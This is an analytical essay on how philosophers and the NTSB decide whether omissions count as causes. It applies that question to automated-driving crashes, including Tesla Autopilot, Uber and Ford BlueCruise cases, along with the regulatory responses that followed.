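Jonathan Schaffer argues in *Causation by Disconnection* (2000) that even some undisputed causes have no physical connection to their effects, because they work by breaking a connection. The parking brake on many heavy lorries is an example. Compressed air holds back a spring, and when the driver lets the air out, the spring clamps the brakes on. The driver has only removed an obstacle, but it would be odd to deny that she caused the brakes to engage. The legal philosopher Michael Moore denies that absences can be causes. In *Disconnection and Responsibility* (2012), Schaffer argues that Moore must then also deny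 that beheading someone causes death, since it kills by cutting off the brain's blood supply. Moore also needs a separate basis for holding people responsible for negligence.

Schaffer has the stronger argument, at least for anyone who investigates machines, because so many safety devices work by releasing or interrupting something. But his view also counts the postman's failure to act as a cause. It counts both omissions in the crash as causes without explaining why anyone would mention those two and leave out the rest.

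### What was supposed to happen

In *Causation in the Law*, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to explain how people choose causes, arguing that courts rely on distinctions from ordinary life. Lipton (1992) writes in *Causation Outside the Law* that one of these distinctions separates the necessary conditions that count as causes of an outcome from those that do not. For omissions, Beebee reports, their criterion was abnormality. Flora normally watered the orchids and the other neighbours never did, so only her failure to water them stands out. Likewise, people may say that a geranium survived a London winter because there was no frost, which is unusual, but they don't mention the absence of geranium-eating koalas, which is normal. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers found good support in recent psychological experiments for the theory's two main principles, abnormality and choice.

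An omission can stand out as a cause because it is unusual or because it breaks a rule. Beebee borrows an example of the second kind from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, in which a man ignores his dog's eye disease and the dog goes blind. People call his neglect a cause even if he has always neglected the dog, because owners have a duty to look after their animals. The same applies to a park ranger who fails to inspect a rotten tree, even on her first day at work.

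Sarah McGrath built a theory of causation on this idea. According to *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013), she holds that whether a neighbour's failure to water the flowers caused them to die depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water them. The rule need not be moral. An alarm clock is supposed to ring at the set time, so its silence can be a cause of someone being late for work.

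Beebee accepts that a definition of this kind fits ordinary speech very well, but she does not believe it describes causation itself. Two people with different ideas of what a drug company should foresee would disagree about whether its silence caused an injury, and no further fact about the drug could settle it. Likewise, two investigators who disagree about what a braking system should do can examine the same wreck and data and still name different causes.

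### Why norms might help

In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) think it is useful that norms influence causal judgments. They distinguish the causal structure of a situation, meaning what would happen if one changed each condition, from the judgment that a particular condition was the cause. The structure includes everything someone could change to get a different result, and they think the judgment picks out what someone should change. A student who drank the night before a test and failed it would have avoided the F if a lion had eaten the teacher, but she'll learn more by thinking about how much she drank.

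In one experiment Halpern and Hitchcock discuss, a receptionist runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one, though professors, unlike assistants, are not allowed to. On a seven-point scale, participants gave an average rating of 5.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and 2.8 to the same statement about the assistant. Halpern and Hitchcock also report a later version by other researchers, in which the assistant's rating rose from 2.51 to 3.53 when the professor was allowed a pen too, even though she did the same thing in both stories. Participants saw her act as less of a cause when someone else had broken a rule, which suggests that a distracted driver could make a weak braking system look less important.

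The effect does not depend on blame. Hitchcock and Knobe described a machine that short-circuits when a red wire and a black wire touch the battery at the same time, although only the black wire is supposed to touch it. Participants rated the red wire's contact as more of a cause (4.9) than the black wire's (2.7).

Another of their stories is closer to the crash because it involves two omissions. Lauren is supposed to oil a machine and Jane is not. Neither does, and the machine breaks down, though either woman could have prevented it. On a scale from zero to six, participants gave an average of 3.34 to the claim that Lauren caused the breakdown and 0.37 to the claim that Jane did.

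### A model of the crash

Halpern and Hitchcock turned this idea into mathematics. They begin with structural equations, which specify how each variable depends on others. In their example of the flowers, the equation is D = H × (1 − W), where D is 1 if the flowers die, H is 1 if the weather is hot and W is 1 if the neighbour waters them. A model of the crash needs one more factor:

**C = O × (1 − D) × (1 − A)**

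Here C is 1 if the car crashes, O is 1 if there is an obstacle in the lane, D is 1 if the driver brakes in time, and A is 1 if the AEB does. On the night of the crash, O was 1 and both D and A were 0, so C = 1 × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) = 1. Changing either D or A to 1 makes one of the factors zero and prevents the crash. Both omissions therefore pass the but-for test, as does the obstacle. Swapping D and A leaves the equation unchanged, so its structure does not rank the driver's omission above the AEB's.

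To rank the candidates, Halpern and Hitchcock order possible situations from more to less normal. Each candidate has what they call a witness, the situation that shows the crash depended on that candidate. The witness for the driver's omission is the situation in which she brakes and the AEB does not. A candidate counts as a cause only if its witness is at least as normal as what actually happened, and the candidate with the most normal witness is the best cause. The table shows the results for the crash under four ideas of what is normal.

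| What people treat as normal | Driver's omission | AEB's omission |
|---|---|---|
| The driver brakes, and the AEB does nothing at this speed | A cause | Not a cause |
| The driver and the AEB both brake | A cause | A cause |
| Drivers often look away, and the AEB brakes | Not a cause | A cause |
| Not acting is always normal | Not a cause | Not a cause |

The first row is the manufacturer's position. The AEB's witness is a situation in which the driver fails to brake and the AEB does more than anyone expects of it. That is less normal than the actual crash, so the AEB drops out. In the second row, each witness has one failure instead of two, and neither is more normal than the other. Putting the driver first requires a further norm, for instance that her duty to watch the road outweighs anything people expect of a backup. The third row uses "normal" in the statistical sense and reverses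 the manufacturer's result. The last row represents philosophers who reject causation by omission, and it leaves the broken-down car as the only cause in the model. (The obstacle counts as a cause in the other rows too, because motorway lanes are normally clear.)

Halpern and Hitchcock do not choose among such orderings. They hold that the equations describe objective facts once someone has selected suitable variables, and that people can give reasons for or against an ordering. This distinction is sensible, but the choice of variables also matters a great deal. This model has no variable for the driver monitor, so nobody using it could name the monitor as a cause.

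The line between acts and omissions is also not always clear. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether holding one's breath is an act or an absence of breathing. In the crash, the AEB did nothing, but the partial driving automation was holding the car at 70 miles per hour. "The car failed to brake" and "the car drove itself into a stopped vehicle" describe the same few seconds. Someone who thinks omissions cause nothing could still accept the second as naming a cause.

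### Three changes to the crash

Suppose the car sounds a collision warning 1.5 seconds before impact, when the obstacle is about 47 metres away. The driver needs roughly that long to react, and the car then needs some 60 metres to stop. If an analyst's model has a variable for whether a warning sounded, its value is 1. If it is changed to 0, the crash still happens, so the warning system seems to have played no part. If the variable is whether a warning sounded *in time*, its value is 0, and changing it to 1 prevents the crash. A company's log is more likely to contain the first variable. The driver's failure to respond to the warning also fails the test, because even a prompt response would have come too late, but her earlier glance at the screen still passes.

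Now suppose the driver is too impaired to respond to any warning, as she was when she fainted. The AEB's omission still passes the test, because automatic braking does not depend on her. The AEB behaves identically in each of the following cases, but people name different causes. If she has had a stroke, nobody expects her to brake, and the AEB's failure is the only omission that could break a norm. If people don't expect the AEB to work at this speed either, neither omission counts as a cause, and they attribute the death to a stroke and a breakdown. If she is drunk, most people will name an action as the cause, her decision to drive.

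A monitor that slowed the car when its driver stopped responding would have helped even here, so whether the monitor's failure to act counts as a cause depends on what we compare it with.

In the last variation, the AEB could again have slowed the car to 40 miles per hour without preventing the collision, so its omission fails the but-for test for the crash. But if the other driver would have survived any impact below 50 miles per hour, the omission passes the test for his death. An impact at 40 carries about a third of the energy of one at 70, so this difference could easily matter more than anything else in the report. An investigator who sets out to explain the crash rather than the death excludes the AEB before considering any norms.

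### "It was not designed to do that"

The manufacturer's reply has more steps than it first appears to:

1. An omission is a cause only if the thing was supposed to act.
2. The system was not supposed to act here.
3. So its failure to act was not a cause.
4. Only causes need fixing.
5. So the system does not need fixing.

The logic is sound, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject step 1, 2 or 4.

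Step 1 is a respectable position, but it helps the manufacturer less than it seems to. Beebee would agree that the AEB's omission caused nothing, but she would say the same of the driver's. Schaffer would count both as causes. To count only the driver's omission as a cause, the manufacturer needs a theory based on norms, and those theories allow many kinds of norm. In the version Beebee sets out, an omission is a cause if it is abnormal *or* breaks a moral, legal, epistemic or other norm. In step 2, it therefore has to show that the AEB's inaction broke none of these norms, of which the manufacturer's specification is only one.

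If a company's specification settled whether a system's failure to act was a cause, the company could remove its products from the list of causes by promising less. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar puzzle from the philosopher Jonathan Livengood, who asked whether people could avoid responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. In the example, a neighbour who is known to be unreliable has agreed to water the flowers. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that she would be no less culpable, but that people might see her as less of a cause and shift some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner who relied on her. A driver who trusted an AEB despite a warning in the manual is in much the same position as the homeowner. Beebee thinks people are stricter with companies, and still count a disreputable drug company's failure to warn of foreseeable side effects as a cause of illness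 even if the company rarely tests its products. In the invented crash, the engineers had chosen the threshold that made the AEB miss the stopped car, so they could have foreseen the danger.

A regulator can change which omissions count as causes by setting a different norm. Schaffer (2011), in *Contrastive Causation in the Law*, argues that courts compare what happened with a specific alternative in which the defendant acted lawfully. If the law requires an AEB to detect stopped cars at up to 50 miles per hour, a lawful AEB might also have missed the stopped car at 70, and the manufacturer's breach of some other rule would make no difference. If the regulator raises the requirement to 80, the same omission in a new car becomes a cause, even though the software and the physics have not changed. Broadbent (2009), in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, argues more generally that what counts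 as a cause in fact is partly a legal question.

This makes step 2 circular if a regulator relies on it. A regulator deciding whether to raise the limit will want to know how many deaths the missing capability has caused. If an omission becomes a cause only once a standard exists, the answer is always none. The regulator needs to count the crashes that the capability would have prevented, which requires the but-for test but no norm.

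Users' expectations matter too. Flora had no duty to water the orchids, but her habit was enough to make her stopping count as a cause. A driver whose AEB has braked for stopped cars a dozen times in town may reasonably be surprised when it does not brake on the motorway. The manufacturer could answer that the system has never worked at that speed. Beebee raises the same kind of problem when she asks whether it is normal or abnormal for Flora to stop watering after thirty days if she always abandons her favours after a month. Beebee sees no principled way to decide, and there may be none for the AEB either.

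The manufacturer also cannot excuse the AEB by arguing that the driver was supposed to brake, because an AEB is there for the times when the driver doesn't. Similarly, an AI agent that checks another agent's work is useful only when that work contains mistakes. Naming the AEB as a cause does not excuse the driver either. The legal philosopher Andrew Simester holds that omissions can be causes, but that one party's failure to prevent a harm cannot relieve another of causal responsibility for it. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, thinks Simester has not fully explained why the law should treat omissions as causes.

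Step 4 is the weakest. The NTSB has already departed from it by asking Ford for a better alert timer. Hitchcock and Knobe come closest to defending it. They think causal judgments tend to direct people to the best thing to change, but they concede that even people who apply the criteria perfectly will sometimes miss the best option.

Their reasons for expecting norms to work support different conclusions here. One is that restoring the abnormal part of a situation to normal usually gives a remedy that works in other cases. That favours correcting the driver if distraction like hers is rare, and correcting the AEB if such distraction is common. Another is that a system's parts depend on each other. If managers made Jane oil the machine, she might neglect her own work, and neither woman would know whose turn it was. This is a serious point in the manufacturer's favour, because an AEB that reacted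 to more objects might brake suddenly for bridges and signs, and drivers who trusted it more might watch the road less. But engineers can measure these drawbacks, which belong to a particular repair and don't show that the gap is harmless.

### A list without end

The best defence of the convention is that investigators need it. Beebee points out that the orchids would have survived if the neighbour's roof had leaked in the right place, or if a cow had wandered in and flicked a glass of water over them with its tail. The woman's car would have stopped if it had carried a better sensor, if the road had had a radar that warned approaching vehicles, or if the broken-down car could have radioed its position. Engineers could build all of these devices. An investigator who listed every device that might have prevented the crash would never finish, and readers could not find the two or three entries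 that mattered.

A norm also protects companies that do more than they have to. If habit alone creates an expectation, Flora becomes a cause when she stops helping, but a neighbour who never helped does not. Similarly, a manufacturer that fitted an imperfect AEB could be named in a report when a rival that fitted none would not. That would be unfair, and it might discourage companies from adding safety features before the law requires them.

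Both points support having some norm, but it need not be the manufacturer's specification. An investigator could ask whether comparable cars detect stopped vehicles at that speed, or whether the manufacturer knew of a practical fix. Either test would exclude the cow and the radio signal, and the company could not change the result by rewriting its manual. The rival without AEB would be judged at least as severely.

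Beebee considers a related rule, under which an absence is a cause only if the missing event could easily have happened. She rejects it because any threshold for "easily" would be arbitrary. That is a serious objection to a theory of what causation is, but it matters much less to an investigating body, which can publish its threshold, apply it to every manufacturer and revise it when cars improve.

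## How have investigators worded the causes of automated-driving crashes since 2016?

The NTSB investigated five crashes that happened between May 2016 and March 2019 while a car was steering itself. Four of the cars were Teslas running Autopilot, a Level 2 system. The fifth was an Uber test car whose operator was supposed to supervise software that Uber hoped would eventually drive alone. In every case a person failed to react in time and no automatic emergency braking took place, so the NTSB had to decide which of these failures to call causes.

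### The crashes

In May 2016, a truck in Williston, Florida, turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 miles per hour. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver, Joshua Brown, died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of Brown's trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

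The January 2018 crash in Culver City, California, hurt nobody. A Tesla Model S was following a larger vehicle at about 21 miles per hour when that vehicle changed lanes, revealing a parked fire truck. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the car's cruise control no longer detected anything ahead, so it accelerated towards the driver's set speed of 80 miles per hour. A collision warning sounded half a second before the car hit the truck at 31 miles per hour.

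Two months later, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot lost track of its lane and steered a Model X into the paved wedge between a highway and an exit ramp. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 miles per hour. An earlier crash had wrecked the barrier's attenuator, a device that cushions such impacts. The driver, who had probably been playing a game on his phone, died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) concluded that he would most likely have survived if the state had repaired the attenuator.

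An Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the operator, who was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the collision.

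The last crash, in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, was nearly a repeat of the first. A truck pulled out of a farm driveway and crossed in front of a Model 3 travelling at 69 miles per hour. The Model 3's driver died when the car went under the trailer. He had switched on the automatic steering 9.9 seconds before the crash, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

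The table shows where the Board put each condition. The last column lists conditions that appear only in the findings. The two short reports, Culver City and Delray Beach, have no list of findings, so for them the column lists conditions that appear only in the discussion.

| Crash | Probable cause | Contributing factors | Findings or discussion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston | **People:** the truck driver did not yield; the Tesla driver was inattentive and relied too much on the automation | **Car:** Autopilot's design let him disengage and ignore Tesla's guidance | **Car:** Autopilot, the collision warning and the AEB did not react to the truck |
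| Culver City | **People:** the driver did not respond to the fire truck and used Autopilot against Tesla's guidance. **Car:** Autopilot's design let him disengage | None | **Car:** it accelerated towards the truck, warned too late and did not brake |
| Mountain View | **Car:** Autopilot steered out of its lane. **People:** the distracted driver did not respond | **Car:** it monitored the driver ineffectively. **People:** state agencies left the attenuator broken, which made his injuries worse | **Car:** the collision warning and the AEB did not detect the attenuator |
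| Tempe | **People:** the operator was looking at her phone and did not monitor the road or the system | **People:** Uber assessed risks poorly, supervised operators poorly and did too little about complacency; the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk; Arizona's oversight was weak | **Car:** the software misclassified the pedestrian and could not brake in an emergency. **People:** Uber had switched off the Volvo's own warning and braking systems |
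| Delray Beach | **People:** the truck driver did not yield; the Tesla driver was inattentive and relied too much on the automation | **Car:** Autopilot's design let him disengage. **People:** Tesla did not limit where Autopilot worked; NHTSA had no method of checking for such limits | **Car:** the collision warning and the AEB did not react to the truck |

Press coverage could have given readers a different picture. Lowy (2017) reported that Autopilot's design limitations had "played a major role" at Williston, but the headline, *Investigators fault driver in Tesla Autopilot crash*, mentioned only one driver's fault and left out the design. After Culver City, E&E News ran the headline *Feds: Tesla's Autopilot design at fault in crash*, although its story made clear that the design was only part of the explanation. The Board had also listed the driver's conduct, and it does not assign fault.

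### Did the Board rank failures to act below actions?

In Mountain View, the car steered towards the barrier, and the probable cause begins with Autopilot "steering the sport utility vehicle into a highway gore area due to system limitations". The car also failed to detect the attenuator, but that failure appears only in the findings. This suggests that the Board counts a car's actions as causes but not its failures to act. The lack of emergency braking fits this pattern, since it appears in none of the five statements of cause.

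The Culver City report breaks the rule in two ways. Its probable cause includes "the Tesla's Autopilot design, which permitted the driver to disengage from the driving task". This faults the design for an omission, doing too little to keep the driver attentive. The car's most obvious action, accelerating towards a parked fire truck, appears only in the body of the report.

The Board is also willing to cite omissions. All five probable causes include something a person failed to do, such as yielding, responding or watching the road. The contributing factors include omissions by Tesla, Uber, NHTSA and the state of Arizona.

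A better explanation is that the Board asks what each person or machine was supposed to do, as the norm-based theories of causation would predict. Drivers are supposed to watch the road, and lane-keeping software is supposed to keep the car in its lane. In Culver City, the cruise control was supposed to return to its set speed once the lane ahead seemed clear, so its acceleration broke no such norm. The Board also used nearly the same phrase about the lack of braking in Williston and Mountain View. In the Mountain View report, it wrote that the systems "were not designed to, and did not," detect the obstacle.

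The Williston report discussed the missing warning and braking in a section headed "Factors Not Affecting the Crash", alongside routine items such as fatigue and mechanical faults. That heading is hard to reconcile with the but-for test, because the car would have hit the trailer more slowly or not at all if the automatic emergency braking (AEB) had recognised it and braked early enough. The section explains that the AEB did not activate because it was not designed to identify crossing trucks, but this does not make the lack of braking irrelevant to the crash.

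A condition was not always left out of the Board's statement because a system was "not designed to" address it. The Board named the design of Autopilot's driver monitoring as a cause even though the monitoring worked as Tesla intended, so Tesla's specification cannot have been its only standard. On a motorway, the Culver City car gave its first alert after the driver's hands had been off the wheel for two or three minutes. Between 8 and 25 miles per hour, the alert came after ten minutes. Touching the wheel cancelled any warning and restarted the count.

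The two gaps differed in what other manufacturers could do at the time. None of the dozen that NHTSA had surveyed reported that its AEB systems could brake for crossing traffic in cars up to model year 2016. Better driver monitoring, however, already existed. The NTSB pointed to a 2018 Cadillac with a camera that tracked the driver's head, and it noted that cars could already identify the type of road they were on. The Board may therefore have been asking, in effect, whether a practical alternative was available. It did not explain its choices in these terms, and five cases are too few to establish a rule. In 2026, it did list a missed obstacle as a contributing factor in one of its Ford investigations.

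### The same crash, three years apart

The two Florida crashes come closest in this group to a controlled comparison. In each, a truck driver failed to yield, an inattentive Tesla driver did not brake, and the car's automatic emergency braking did not respond to a trailer crossing the road. Both crashes happened on roads with cross traffic. Tesla's manual advised drivers to use Autopilot on limited-access highways, which have ramps instead of junctions, but the software allowed it on almost any road with clear lane markings.

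The probable causes of the two crashes are almost identical, but the contributing factors differ. Of the Williston crash, the Board said that Autopilot's design had contributed to the driver's overreliance. Of the Delray Beach crash, it said that the design had contributed to the crash itself, as had Tesla's "failure to limit the use of the system" to suitable conditions and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking that manufacturers set such limits.

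At the time of the Williston crash, too, Tesla had not restricted its system to the conditions for which it was designed, and NHTSA had not developed a method of verifying such restrictions. In 2017, the Board recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers adopt the restrictions and that NHTSA develop the method. Tesla sent no official response, and NHTSA replied that it had no current plans to develop one. When the Board explained the Delray Beach crash in January 2020, it could therefore hold both organisations to specific recommendations. Recommending an action apparently allows an investigating body to name its omission as a cause later.

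The Board also ranked Autopilot's design lower in its Delray Beach statement than in its Culver City statement five months earlier, although it described the design in similar words. The presence of a truck driver who had broken a traffic law may explain this. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example of the missing pens, people saw the assistant as less of a cause when the professor had broken a rule. The fire truck at Culver City was attending an earlier collision, so there was no second rule-breaker to rank first. The Board did not explain the change in its reports, and it may simply have been inconsistent.

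At Tempe, the Board traced Uber's failings to an "inadequate safety culture" but ranked them below the operator's distraction. At the public meeting, however, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by a company that had not put safety first (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019). Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone would predict that the probable cause puts the operator's distraction first, although the Board did spell out the company's part in the next sentence.

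The Board issued 19 findings on the Tempe crash and six probable and contributing causes, according to Transport Topics. Much of the detail an engineer would want is in the findings. In one, the Board concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. Uber made those systems available again after the crash but before the Board had published any statement of cause, so the statement can't have prompted that repair.

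### A cause or a defect?

The NTSB explains individual crashes and can only recommend changes. NHTSA regulates cars and can order a recall, but if no binding standard covers a system, it must first establish that the system has a safety-related defect. Federal law requires NHTSA to protect the public from "unreasonable risk" of accidents arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, so a defect need not have caused any particular crash. According to the NTSB, NHTSA's guidance calls for a forward-looking analysis so that the agency can act before a defect seriously injures anyone.

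The guidance also covers foreseeable misuse. Under it, a system that lets a driver give up control without adequately allowing for a distracted driver having to take it back "may also be an unreasonable risk to safety", even if the driver has ignored the manual. On paper, NHTSA's test is well suited to design gaps because it does not depend on deciding what caused a given death.

NHTSA applied the test more narrowly in its first Autopilot inquiry, which it opened on 28 June 2016 in response to the Williston crash and closed less than seven months later. On a test track, the Tesla's automatic emergency braking (AEB) avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither the Tesla nor a Mercedes used for comparison responded effectively to crossing vehicles. NHTSA did not consider this a defect, since no manufacturer claimed that its AEB could do it. In its closing report, which the NTSB quotes, NHTSA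 said it had found no defects "nor any incidents in which the systems did not perform as designed".

"In this crash, Tesla's system worked as designed," the NTSB's Sumwalt said in September 2017, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017). He added that the system had given Brown "far too much leeway" to turn his attention elsewhere. NHTSA agreed that the system had worked as designed, but only the NTSB treated the design itself as part of the problem.

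In 2020 the NTSB listed what it thought NHTSA had missed in evaluating Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA had described the steering-wheel sensor without evaluating whether it kept drivers engaged. It had looked at Tesla's precautions against misuse without measuring how much misuse there was, although Tesla's driving logs could have helped. It had also noted which roads Autopilot was meant for, but had not analysed the risk of people using it elsewhere. The NTSB asked NHTSA to evaluate Autopilot again, this time for foreseeable misuse, and to order corrective action if it found a defect.

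NHTSA opened a second inquiry in August 2021, after a series of crashes in which Teslas struck vehicles at emergency scenes. The earliest crash on its list was the one in Culver City. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, though it disagreed with the agency's analysis. According to the recall notice, Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla's remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent and added further checks on the driver.

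NHTSA closed the second inquiry in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It concluded that foreseeable misuse had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes, and that Tesla's weak method of keeping drivers engaged did not suit a system that allowed them so much freedom. It then opened a third inquiry, into whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued in updated cars and owners could reverse part of the remedy. In March 2026, the NTSB still listed its 2020 request for an evaluation of Autopilot as open, with an "acceptable response".

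The 2023 defect was much the same gap that the Board had described at Williston. By then NHTSA had hundreds more crashes to examine, but it had also changed its question from whether Autopilot performed as designed to whether the design allowed for how people would use it. Tesla said that drivers were safer with Autopilot than without it, and told Fortune (2019) that its quarterly data supported this. Even if that were true on average, better monitoring might still have prevented some of the remaining crashes.

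### What happened to the recommendations

The NTSB numbers its highway recommendations by year, so H-17-42 dates from 2017. It also grades the responses to them. "Open" means the Board is still pursuing a recommendation, and "superseded" means a newer one has replaced it. The table compares these grades with where each problem appears in the statements of cause.

| What the Board asked for | From whom | Place of the problem in the five cause statements | Latest grade in the Board's reports |
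|---|---|---|---|
| Define, record and report data on what the automation was doing (H-17-37, -39, -40) | Department of Transportation and NHTSA | None | Closed in 2026: unacceptable action, superseded |
| Verify that carmakers limit where Level 2 systems work (H-17-38) | NHTSA | Contributing factor at Delray Beach | Open in 2020: unacceptable |
| Limit where the systems work (H-17-41) | Six carmakers | Contributing factor at Delray Beach | Open in 2020: acceptable for five, unacceptable for Tesla |
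| Sense the driver's engagement better (H-17-42) | Six carmakers | Probable cause at Culver City; contributing factor in the other Tesla crashes | Open in 2026: acceptable for five, unacceptable for one |
| Develop and then require driver-monitoring standards (H-20-3, -4) | NHTSA | As above | Closed in 2026: acceptable action, superseded |
| Help develop those standards (H-20-7) | SAE International | As above | Closed in 2026: unacceptable, no response |

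The requests on data recording concerned a gap that could not have caused any of the crashes, and they made little progress. The Department of Transportation had not replied by 2020. NHTSA favoured voluntary measures until the industry could agree on what to record. In December 2024 it amended its rule on event data recorders, which store a car's speed and other data around a crash. It lengthened the required recording from 5 seconds to 20 but added nothing about automation. The department and NHTSA had planned to consult on adding automation data, but NHTSA dropped the plan in 2025.

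In its 2026 Ford report, the NTSB then replaced all three requests with the new request on data recording and graded the response to it "unacceptable". The 2017 request on reporting crashes had partly succeeded, because NHTSA had ordered manufacturers in 2021 to report certain crashes involving automation.

The Board named driver monitoring in its statements of cause for all four Tesla crashes, yet NHTSA had still set no standard for it by March 2026. So the data requests may not have failed just because those statements left out the missing data. NHTSA did get a better grade on driver monitoring, "acceptable", for continuing its research. The Board's Ford report replaced the driver-monitoring requests with a more specific one, under which monitors would also have to distinguish a driver watching the road from one watching a phone held in front of it.

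In 2017 the US National Transportation Safety Board sent recommendations H-17-41 and H-17-42 to Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Tesla. The first five described what they were doing or planned to do. Tesla said it would evaluate the recommendations (Fortune, 2017), but by 2020 it had not officially answered either. It told investigators that limits on where a system may operate were "not applicable" to Level 2 cars, because the driver decides where to use them. Tesla was also the only one of the six whose design the Board had named in its statements of cause for these crashes.

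The Board's requests for driver-monitoring standards also drew different responses. After the same crash, the Board asked NHTSA and SAE International, in almost the same words, to develop the standards together. NHTSA continued with research, and SAE never responded to the Board. NHTSA told investigators in 2025 that SAE had shown little interest in taking part. In both comparisons, the cause statement was the same for every recipient, so it cannot explain why some responded and others did not.

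However, the grades measure how organisations respond to the Board, not whether cars become safer. Tesla changed Autopilot without officially replying. After Williston, it shortened the time before alerts and began locking out drivers who triggered too many in one trip. At the speed it was travelling, the Model 3 at Delray Beach would have alerted its driver after about 25 seconds without detecting his hands, whereas the older car at Culver City allowed minutes. The Model 3 had gone less than eight seconds without detecting his hands before the crash, so the improvement made no difference to him.

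A label might still have influenced how organisations responded, but the effect of the wording can't be separated from other possible influences. In January 2020, the Board named NHTSA as a contributor to the Delray Beach crash, and the agency opened its second Autopilot inquiry the following year. By then, more Teslas had crashed, a new administration had taken office, and the Board had separately asked for that inquiry.

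The cars' failure to brake is the strongest evidence that a cause can get attention without being named. The NTSB left it out of all five cause statements, but used its Mountain View report to ask NHTSA to test collision avoidance systems against roadside hardware, crossing vehicles and other common obstacles, and to repeat a 2015 request for tests at higher speeds. NHTSA has since issued a binding standard for automatic emergency braking, which the NTSB says covers stationary cars ahead at highway speed and at night. Driver monitoring, which the NTSB had repeatedly named, still had no equivalent American standard. The European Union, where the NTSB's statements have no official force, has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024.

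## What do two similar Ford crashes show about calling a missed obstacle a cause?

The NTSB had left the lack of automatic braking out of five earlier statements of cause. In its March 2026 report on the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, it treated much the same failure inconsistently. In each crash, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E was traveling at night at more than 70 miles per hour, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode, when it hit a car that had stopped in its lane. Neither the driver nor the automation braked or steered away. The NTSB named the Ford's inability to detect and respond to the obstacle as a contributing factor in San Antonio, but not in Philadelphia.

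### The crashes and the statements

On 24 February 2024, shortly before 10 p.m., the first Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone when it hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the middle lane of an interstate in San Antonio. According to the NTSB, the road was straight and lit, and an attentive driver could have seen the Honda from about 400 metres, or 12 seconds, away. A driver some way ahead saw it and changed lanes. The Ford's driver, who showed no signs of intoxication, was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road three times, for about one second in total. The Honda's driver died. His blood alcohol was probably nearly four times the legal limit, which may be why he had stopped there.

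Just over a week later, at 3:16 a.m., the second Ford hit a Hyundai Elantra in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph, where the limit was 45 because of roadworks. The Elantra's driver had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota Prius to help. The Ford's driver was facing forward but probably looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, which the driver monitor could not distinguish from looking at the road. Investigators estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre; the legal limit was 0.08. The drivers of both stopped cars died. One was standing beside the Elantra and the other was getting out of it.

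| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | The driver did not respond. He was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, because he relied too much on the automation and had disengaged from driving. | The driver did not respond. She was impaired by alcohol, perhaps made worse by cannabis, and distracted, probably by her phone, because she relied too much on the automation and misused it. |
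| First contributing factor | The automation, including the AEB, could not detect and respond to the stopped car. | She was driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. |
| Second contributing factor | The Honda was standing in the lane, perhaps because its driver was impaired. | Ford had not properly integrated its speed management with the automation, which allowed excessive speed. |

In a single finding on both crashes, the Board concluded that the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness was "likely outside the capabilities" of the Fords' collision warning and AEB systems. The synopsis that the NTSB issued for its public meeting already had both statements in their final wording, so the difference between them did not arise in later editing.

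### What the sensors recorded

The Mach-E's automatic emergency braking (AEB) combines signals from a camera and radar. It brakes only if its confidence that it has found a hazard reaches 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. A collision warning requires less confidence, because a false warning does less harm than unnecessary sudden braking.

The NTSB published the BlueCruise computer's data from the last two seconds before the Philadelphia crash, recorded five times a second. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, the system was tracking a moving vehicle about 71 metres ahead and to the right, probably a Hyundai Genesis whose driver had just swerved around the stopped cars. The next six readings show no vehicle. The system first registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, when the Elantra was 15 metres away, but with a confidence of 0. It requested a collision warning only in the last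 0.2 seconds, too late for any driver to react.

The camera never identified a threat, so the investigators think the late detection came from the radar alone. Radar often picks up bridges and other fixed objects, so manufacturers may prevent their cars from braking on radar alone. But the Elantra was in the camera's view. A low-resolution still from one second before impact shows it and what looks like a person beside it. Meanwhile, the Ford's speed rose from 70.7 to 72.3 mph, although the driver was not pressing the accelerator.

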